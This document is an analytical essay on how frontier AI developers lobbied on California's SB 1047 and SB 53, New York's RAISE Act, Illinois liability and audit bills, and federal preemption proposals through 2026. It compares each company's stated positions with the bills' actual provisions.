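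Judged by its likely effect, Anthropic's letter to Newsom was weak support for the bill. Newsom was about to decide on a bill that much of the industry opposed, and signing it became easier to defend once a frontier developer had told him that it could comply and that the bill would probably do more good than harm. But the letter was not an endorsement, which Anthropic had promised only if all its amendments were adopted.

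Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, contrasting the new bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the previous year's effort. That description fits the version Anthropic objected to in July 2024 much better than the amended one. Anthropic had told Newsom that the amended bill's protocols were flexible and left the details to each company.

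### OpenAI's opposition

OpenAI sent its letter to Wiener on the same day, 21 August, and copied Newsom. Its position was a plain "oppose". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but believed that the federal government should regulate them (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thinly. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He said states could still deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

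Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right. Kwon mentioned the protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board, but he objected to a state running them and did not say what was wrong with their content. Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* that OpenAI had used four pages to make one criticism. Some later summaries include arguments that OpenAI did not make. Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists objections to outside evaluations and incident reporting, neither of which appears in the letter.

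The argument for federal rules has some merit, since Washington has better access to intelligence on weapons and a company that operates nationally has good reason to want one set of duties. But in August 2024 no federal law existed to replace SB 1047. The three bills in Congress that Kwon said OpenAI supported dealt with the US AI Safety Institute, research resources and education, and none would have put binding safety duties on developers. In practice, OpenAI's position meant no such duties for the time being. Anthropic, writing to Newsom the same day, agreed that the issue might in theory belong in Washington but doubted that Congress would act in time.

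OpenAI was under nonprofit control when it took this position. It opposed the bill after the August amendments, and according to Ghaffary (2024) it had lobbyists registered to work on the bill. If nonprofit control was meant to make the company accept costly safety rules, it did not do so here.

### Google and Meta

Google registered a position of "oppose unless amended". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Google argued that the safety rules would burden developers, that testing requirements and state oversight could fragment regulation, and that California should align with federal efforts. Trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed the bill.

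Google's case was therefore close to OpenAI's, as their similar businesses would suggest. OpenAI's "oppose" filing was less conditional than Google's, the opposite of what one would expect if nonprofit control had made OpenAI more willing to accept safety rules.

Meta registered only "concerns", the mildest label that any of the bill's critics among the developers used, but its letter was much harsher. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to Wiener in June of "significant concerns", and said that the bill required compliance with standards that did not exist and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also said that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported. The registered positions alone wrongly suggest that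 Meta was closer to Anthropic than to Google.

Meta had a specific commercial reason to object. Amendments in June clarified that developers did not need to be able to shut down copies outside their control, which addressed one concern about open weights. But the final bill still required developers to take reasonable care that altered copies of their models did not cause critical harm. Someone who fine-tuned a model replaced the original company as its developer only if they spent more than $10 million and used a very large amount of computation. If a user stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model without spending that much, the original developer could still have been held responsible for not guarding against it. Meta's position is therefore what one would expect from its business model, and its corporate form adds little to the explanation.

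### Elon Musk and xAI

Elon Musk gave the clearest endorsement of anyone who ran a frontier developer. In late August he posted on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had called for AI regulation for more than 20 years.

Musk wrote in his own name. Future of Life Institute's comparison of the companies lists his post in xAI's column but no letter or filing from the company itself. xAI was also linked to the bill through its adviser Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, backed it (Fortune, 2024). The Center's lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. None of this amounts to an official xAI position, although Musk controlled the company and SB 1047 would have bound it once it trained a large enough model.

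Musk's post fits poorly with the idea that legal form determines lobbying. xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status three months earlier, yet Musk backed a bill that nonprofit-controlled OpenAI opposed. His beliefs as xAI's controlling founder explain this better. Rivalry may also have played a part, since he was suing OpenAI at the time. Posting also takes little effort, and Musk did not sign a letter on xAI's behalf or, so far as is known, have its lobbyists support the bill.

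### The veto

At least 113 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. He vetoed it three weeks later, on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He wrote that any rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

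In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz answered the message line by line and said the safeguards in question mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. The objection about small models is also an odd reason to have no law at all, since a law for large models would not have stopped California from passing another for small ones.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill differed from the companies' main arguments. He rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also objected that the bill left out small models, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had complained about. Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to raise the computing threshold, which would have exempted more models. Newsom's reasoning came closest to a point in Amodei's August letter, that methods for reducing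 catastrophic risk were changing quickly, though Amodei had concluded from this that the law should be adaptable.

Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons, so it does not establish how much the companies' lobbying influenced him. He committed to working with the legislature on another approach and agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

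## Positions on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and later state bills

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. Their final report of June 2025 recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies would decide how to manage the risks of their models but would have to disclose what they did. Wiener based SB 53 on this advice. The bill required much less of developers than SB 1047 had, so a company's position on it is a better test of whether the company would back any binding state rule than of what it would give up for safety.

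### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on the large ones, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. According to the staff analysis of the nearly final bill, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year;
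- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and not punish them for going to the authorities.

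A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escape control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. A developer that promised very little could comply by publishing its promises and keeping them. The law also defines an incident narrowly. A company would have to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft led to death or injury.

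SB 53 omits most of the substantive duties in SB 1047. It does not require developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe, hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or be able to shut a model down, and it does not require cloud companies to check their customers. It also creates no new liability for harm, as Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. Earlier versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, and protected contractors who reported dangers. Wiener dropped all three provisions to meet opponents' objections.

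SB 53 is tougher than the final SB 1047 in one respect. If a developer skips a test that its own framework requires, the attorney general can seek a fine even if nobody is harmed. The fine can be up to $1 million, which is a small sum for such a company.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and shortly before the final votes. Unlike in 2024, it set no conditions. It was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of registered supporters.

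Anthropic said it still preferred federal rules, but that progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had expressed much the same preference to Newsom in August 2024, but the Future of Life Institute read it as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state action.

SB 53 included most of the changes that Anthropic had requested the year before and the legislature had refused. It gave companies 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, and it dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, identity checks on cloud customers, and the open-ended category in the definition of catastrophic harm. Before any harm occurred, companies could be fined mainly for failing to publish or follow their own documents or for making false statements, which is close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024.

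SB 53 has no provision like the one Anthropic requested in 2024 on liability for poor protocols. Anthropic still endorsed the bill and did not mention liability in its list of future improvements.

Anthropic asked for more detail about companies' tests but did not ask for the audit requirement to be restored. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some dangerous models, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Wiener's amendments to SB 53 had just removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, leaving a state department to make recommendations to the legislature.

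### What the endorsement cost

The main reason to discount Anthropic's support for SB 53 is that, as the company wrote in its announcement, the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Anthropic already published its Responsible Scaling Policy and long reports on its new models. The confidential summaries about internal use probably meant some extra work, but not much for a company of its size.

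The greater burden of SB 53 for Anthropic was that it could no longer freely abandon its safety commitments. A company can still weaken its safety framework under the law, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic wanted to drop a promised test to catch up with a rival, it would have to do so publicly or risk a fine. The fine, at most $1 million per violation, would barely matter to Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity would probably deter it more.

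Anthropic also stood to gain from a law that bound its competitors. It argued that without one, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. A company could make this argument because of its mission or its self-interest.

Ease of compliance does not explain why only Anthropic endorsed SB 53, because by Anthropic's account Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices and could have complied nearly as easily. The endorsement is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's position differed from theirs, but little evidence of whether it would accept a burdensome rule. Legal form does not easily explain the difference either, because OpenAI was under nonprofit control at the time.

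### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August, about a month before the legislature voted. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), does not mention SB 53. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, recommended that California "harmonize" its rules with federal and international ones by treating a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

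OpenAI had already announced it would sign the Code and had committed to evaluations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, so under Lehane's proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

Lehane argued that federal bodies could carry out tests that a state could not, because some tests require secret information and national security expertise. He warned that inconsistent rules would help Chinese companies, and compared the danger to burdening California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) said a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". Lehane also appealed to the company's mission, describing OpenAI as "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", although the nonprofit controlled a business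 with outside investors.

The pseudonymous writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage" aimed at the core of SB 53. Comparison with the EU supports that reading. Wiener's office noted that companies give their safety plans to European officials in private, whereas SB 53 makes them publish theirs. Letting companies sign the Code instead of complying with SB 53 would have removed the public disclosure that was the bill's main purpose. An agreement with CAISI could have provided even less of what SB 53 requires, since it need not involve a published framework or whistleblower protections.

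Lehane was right that Washington is better placed than California to test models for weapons risks, but SB 53 left the testing to the companies. It required them to publish their own methods and results, and the state needs no secret information for that.

The final law contains a much narrower kind of harmonisation, under which the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). It is unclear whether Lehane's letter influenced that provision.

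Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Government Technology listed OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents". IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, citing *Politico*, found no public opposition from either company and attributed the resistance to lobbying groups. The Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance for OpenAI, and the company is not on the committee's list of opponents.

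OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, but it opposed the bill in substance. If Newsom had insisted on Lehane's proposal, the bill would have bound OpenAI in name only. OpenAI's position was milder than its outright opposition in 2024, but SB 53 was also a far milder bill than the one it opposed that year.

### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

Meta does not seem to have commented on SB 53 until the legislature had passed it, when it said that the bill had areas for improvement but was a step in the right direction. After the signing, its spokesperson called the law "a positive step". The first comment may have made it slightly easier for Newsom to sign, but the second came too late to have any effect, so KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* is too generous in treating Meta's response as a sign that other developers "got behind" Wiener's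 effort. Before the signing, trade groups whose members included some of the large developers were urging a veto, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

Meta's milder tone than in 2024 makes sense given its business model, because SB 53 created no liability for altered copies of open-weight models.

Google left public advocacy to its trade association, TechNet, which registered its position as "oppose unless amended". Microsoft appears to have taken no public position. The Future of Life Institute found no public position from xAI either, although Musk had endorsed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. xAI was an ordinary company both times, so its legal form does not explain the difference between Musk's endorsement and the company's later silence.

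### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, told Transformer that companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023 (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). He wanted a legal minimum that would hold even when a company was under pressure to meet a profit target or raise money.

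The version of the RAISE Act that passed was much stricter than SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. According to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025), Bores compared this to stopping a tobacco company from selling a product it knew caused cancer, and said opponents had fought this provision fiercely. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and the theft of a model would have counted as one even if nobody was hurt. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

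Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, criticised the RAISE Act on X as "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* later used this criticism against the law. Clark also warned that large fines for minor technical violations could endanger smaller companies, and said state bills should stick to transparency. Bores replied that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

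Bores had the better argument about small companies, but Clark's complaint about definitions has more merit, because a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" leaves a great deal for courts to decide. The criticism came from Anthropic, the developer most willing to support state safety laws, while the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision. It was consistent with the company's earlier objections to SB 1047. Anthropic much preferred laws that made developers disclose and follow their own plans to laws that let a state decide how safe a model had to be.

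The Future of Life Institute recorded no position on RAISE for either Anthropic or OpenAI, and listed Google and Meta as opposing it through trade groups. Lehane had argued that signing the European Code should satisfy California's rules. Ten days later, the two legislators who wrote RAISE, Gounardes and Bores, used OpenAI's support for the Code to argue for their bill. Their joint statement, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), argued that if OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon could accept the Code voluntarily, New York's requirements could not be impossible to meet. This is a good answer to complaints about the cost of compliance, but not to the complaint that a company should not have to report the same thing to several governments.

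Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline, and the state gained an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed a law that "harmonizes directly with existing rules" instead of adding to a patchwork.

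An early version of the law also required independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames the removal of that requirement on months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", but does not divide the blame among companies. After the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the law and repeated their calls for federal legislation. By April 2026, OpenAI was citing its collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York as proof that it supported safety rules, though its best-known intervention in California had been a request to be exempted from them.

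### The Illinois liability bill

As news outlets reported in April 2026, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, an Illinois bill to protect AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. OpenAI gave *Wired* a statement supporting the bill, and Anthropic confirmed to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that it opposed the bill.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have exempted AI developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, unless the developer caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by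 the EU's Code or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had recommended the same two routes to Newsom, but in Illinois they would also have protected developers from lawsuits.

Munis consulted two law professors, who both thought the bill very weak. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not typically require victims of highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness, and that intent would be especially hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in return for very little. For example, a developer might have carelessly written a protocol with no useful test for biological weapons, followed it exactly, and released a model that helped someone start an epidemic. The victims could not have won damages from the developer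 unless its carelessness amounted to recklessness.

Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, because the shield covered only very large disasters and not reckless conduct. But Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its July 2024 letter, which argued that a company should be liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. SB 3444 would have protected such a company. Anthropic's opposition is better evidence of a real difference between it and OpenAI than anything in the debate over SB 53, because the bill would have given Anthropic valuable legal protection.

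OpenAI soon retreated. In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to the *Transformer* article quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it moved towards consistent national standards, but had not commented on the safe harbor, and some people had taken its silence as an endorsement.

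The text of SB 3444 makes this explanation hard to accept. The bill made publishing safety protocols a condition for receiving a liability shield, and a developer that published nothing would only have lost that protection. Without the shield, almost nothing in the bill would have given developers a reason to comply. OpenAI may have cared more about consistent rules than about liability, but it could hardly have missed that the bill's main effect was to protect developers from liability.

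The bill never left committee. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

### Agreement on audits

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 but backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261. The bill's official synopsis (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026) describes public safety and child protection plans for frontier developers and large chatbot providers. Munis reports that the bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This liability would have cost OpenAI much more than Anthropic because OpenAI has a very large consumer business. Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is therefore less impressive than its opposition to the liability shield in SB 3444.

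A successor bill, SB 315, focused on catastrophic risks, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to accept. Both companies had endorsed it by mid-May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It also adds the audits that California and New York had dropped. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as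 the most significant difference between the three states' laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
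| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious risks | None | Employees who work on serious risks |

An auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, not whether the framework is good enough. Letting an outsider read internal documents and publish a verdict is still a real obligation. In August 2024, Anthropic worried about how the state might use the audits in SB 1047, and it did not mention audits when it proposed improvements to SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. By May 2026, both companies had moved towards stricter rules.

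SB 315 also divided the developers roughly by legal form. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of the "fierce tech lobby" against the bill. This does not establish what Google, Meta or Microsoft individually wanted. OpenAI had been closer to Google than to Anthropic on SB 1047 and SB 53, but it sided with Anthropic on SB 315.

The dates suggest that becoming a PBC did not cause OpenAI's change of position. OpenAI converted in October 2025, between its letter to Newsom and its support for SB 315, but it was already a PBC when it backed the liability shield in April 2026 and still one in May, when it disowned the shield and endorsed the audits. The public reaction to SB 3444 is a likelier reason for the timing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had called that bill a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". OpenAI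 said it supported SB 3444 because it wanted consistent state rules. That explains why it would accept a law modelled on SB 53, but not why it would accept audits that no other state required.

### Children and chatbots

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in unqualified "support" of a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots (*Senate Bill 1119*, 2026). Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill. OpenAI supported it even though its large consumer business gave it a reason to resist such rules.

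In its letter on SB 1119, OpenAI wrote that the bill built on youth safety measures that the company had long supported and had already put into its products. This position resembles Anthropic's on SB 53, since each company gave its clearest endorsement to a bill that required much of what it was already doing.

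## Statements on federal preemption and national rules

Congress could override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law with a single preemption clause. Just Security explains that the wording of such a clause determines how many state laws it displaces. A developer that asks for "one national standard" may therefore want strict federal rules, weak ones or none.

### Kinds of preemption

A moratorium bars states from regulating AI and sets no federal standard. A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed, while a floor lets them set stricter rules. Congress can also preempt only state rules on development, meaning how companies train and test models before release, and let states regulate how people use them. A development-only clause works like a ceiling if it comes with federal duties, and like a moratorium if it doesn't.

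A moratorium, for example, would cancel the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 without replacing them. A federal ceiling that required only published safety frameworks would also cancel them, while a federal floor would let them continue. A clause that preempted only state laws on AI development would probably cancel the audits but not a state law on children's use of chatbots.

| Proposal | Kind of preemption | Federal duties on frontier developers | Result by early December 2026 |
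|---|---|---|---|
| House provision, May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | None | Senate struck it out, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Close to a moratorium; no agreed text | None agreed | Dropped |
| Executive order, December 2025, and the proposal that followed | Broad, but only if Congress agrees | Very few | Congress has not enacted it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Development only, for three years | Disclosure, incident reports, audits | Draft, reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
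| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Much the same | Not passed; since revised |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Overrides state laws | Duty of care; government could block models | No deal |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Floor | Audits; government could block models | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | Floor | Government tests and safety standards | Discussion draft |
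| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Floor | Approval before release | Introduced |

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, the House passed a pure ten-year moratorium. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have overridden every state AI law except generally applicable ones and replaced them with "essentially nothing". According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee feared that the halt broke a Senate rule on what a budget bill may contain, so it rewrote the provision to require states to stop regulating AI if they wanted federal broadband money. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision.

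Several developers submitted comments to the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic called for government testing of models for national security risks and for tighter export controls on chips, but its submission did not mention preemption.

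OpenAI's proposal was close to a moratorium because its voluntary arrangement would not bind anyone. It was also a retreat from OpenAI's 2023 position, when the company openly wanted the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In May 2025, Altman told senators that OpenAI could hardly comply with 50 different sets of rules and asked for one light-touch federal framework.

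Dario Amodei criticized the moratorium in a June *New York Times* op-ed. He argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and that the country would end up with neither state rules nor a national policy. He wanted a federal transparency standard requiring every frontier developer to disclose how it tests for and reduces serious risks. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he would have let states pass narrow disclosure rules in the meantime, as long as those rules later gave way to the federal standard.

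Republican leaders tried again late in 2025, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in December after members of both parties objected. Trump signed an executive order the same month. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. He also told two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to write a recommendation for Congress.

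Their proposal came out in early 2026. A speaker in a discussion published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described it as three pages that combined very broad preemption with very little federal policy. Common Dreams quotes its central demand, that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Formally, it would have preempted only state regulation of AI development, but it included so few federal duties that it would have worked much like the moratorium. Its scope was also hard to predict because it used phrases such as "undue burden" that, according to Just Security, have no established meaning in preemption law.

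Trade associations did much of the campaigning for a single national rulebook, so the campaign is hard to attribute to particular developers. It is not established what Meta, Microsoft and xAI each wanted from these attempts, though they may have commented on them.

### Anthropic's apparent contradiction

Anthropic says that it prefers federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it opposed the moratorium, which would have removed the state laws without setting a national standard. These positions are consistent because Anthropic preferred a binding national standard to state laws, and state laws to no rules. Its endorsement of SB 53 three months later followed the same order of preference.

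OpenAI also preferred federal rules, but it tried to avoid state safety laws in the meantime, while Anthropic was willing to accept them until Congress acted. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when no federal law existed to replace it, and in March 2025 it offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. Congress passed no federal rules in either year.

If Congress had adopted Amodei's transparency standard in 2025 and barred states from going further, no state could have required much more than SB 53 does. In 2026, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement, which Anthropic endorsed that year. Amodei's 2025 offer was consistent, but he was prepared to give up state powers for a fairly weak federal law.

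### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Attitudes in Washington changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model was better than any before it at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Bullock, the White House had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks, but within weeks it was setting up voluntary testing of new models. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious bill to combine preemption with substantial federal duties.

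The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development covered whatever a developer did before deployment, and that generally applicable laws would survive. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to audits twice a year by auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal testing body. The disclosure and audit duties would also have expired after three years.

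Some of these duties went further than state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that penalties could have reached $1 million a day. Unlike SB 53, the draft would have made companies report even safety incidents that caused no harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for the documents that companies publish. Bullock illustrates why that matters with xAI, which complies with SB 53 through a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company write a better one.

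But the draft would preempt more state law than its federal duties would replace. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office acknowledged it would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. Neither law has much to do with catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the current minimum standard into a federal maximum.

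Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. He would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which federal audits replace state audits, federal incident reports replace state ones, and so on, but he doubted that courts would read "specifically regulating" that narrowly. He also objected that the federal part let CAISI punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor but left unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate.

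Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the relevant parts as the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Obernolte's office promised a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The new preemption covered state rules on those subjects and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, generally left states in charge of regulating how people deploy and use AI. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the narrower bill, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

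The original FRONTIER Act was therefore close to one-to-one preemption, but the preemption was permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this and to letting developers decide whether to release a dangerous model, although the government could have halted deployment afterwards. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that many Democrats considered the preemption unacceptable.

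### The terms OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published terms for preemption within a week of the Great American AI Act draft. OpenAI (2026) released its policy agenda on 3 June, the day before the draft. The company praised SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law as steps towards a federal framework, and asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and build up a body of independent assessors. It also wanted CAISI to watch for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI would support preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once such a "comprehensive" framework existed.

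This was a substantial change from March 2025, when OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws. OpenAI now accepted mandatory federal evaluations, and state laws until those evaluations were in place. However, the agenda does not mention any power to block a model.

OpenAI also published a longer federal blueprint that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the blueprint's testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to test every frontier release. In the blueprint, OpenAI also favoured liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, which fits its retreat from the Illinois liability shield in May. The institute noted that OpenAI had stated its position on liability as a single principle and left others to turn it into a usable legal standard.

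Anthropic (2026) set out stricter terms in its Advanced AI Framework a week after OpenAI's agenda. Congress should not preempt state law, it wrote, without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Those measures include:

- tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, with published results;
- a public risk report every six months, which an independent evaluator would review;
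- fines that rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue;
- a way for the government to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

Some of the framework's terms reversed what Anthropic had asked for on SB 1047. The framework's whistleblower protection includes contractors and covers reports of any activity that poses a serious risk to public safety. Anthropic had been wary of California's audits, but now asked for outside evaluation within six months of a law's enactment. Anthropic still wanted developers to have 15 days to report an incident.

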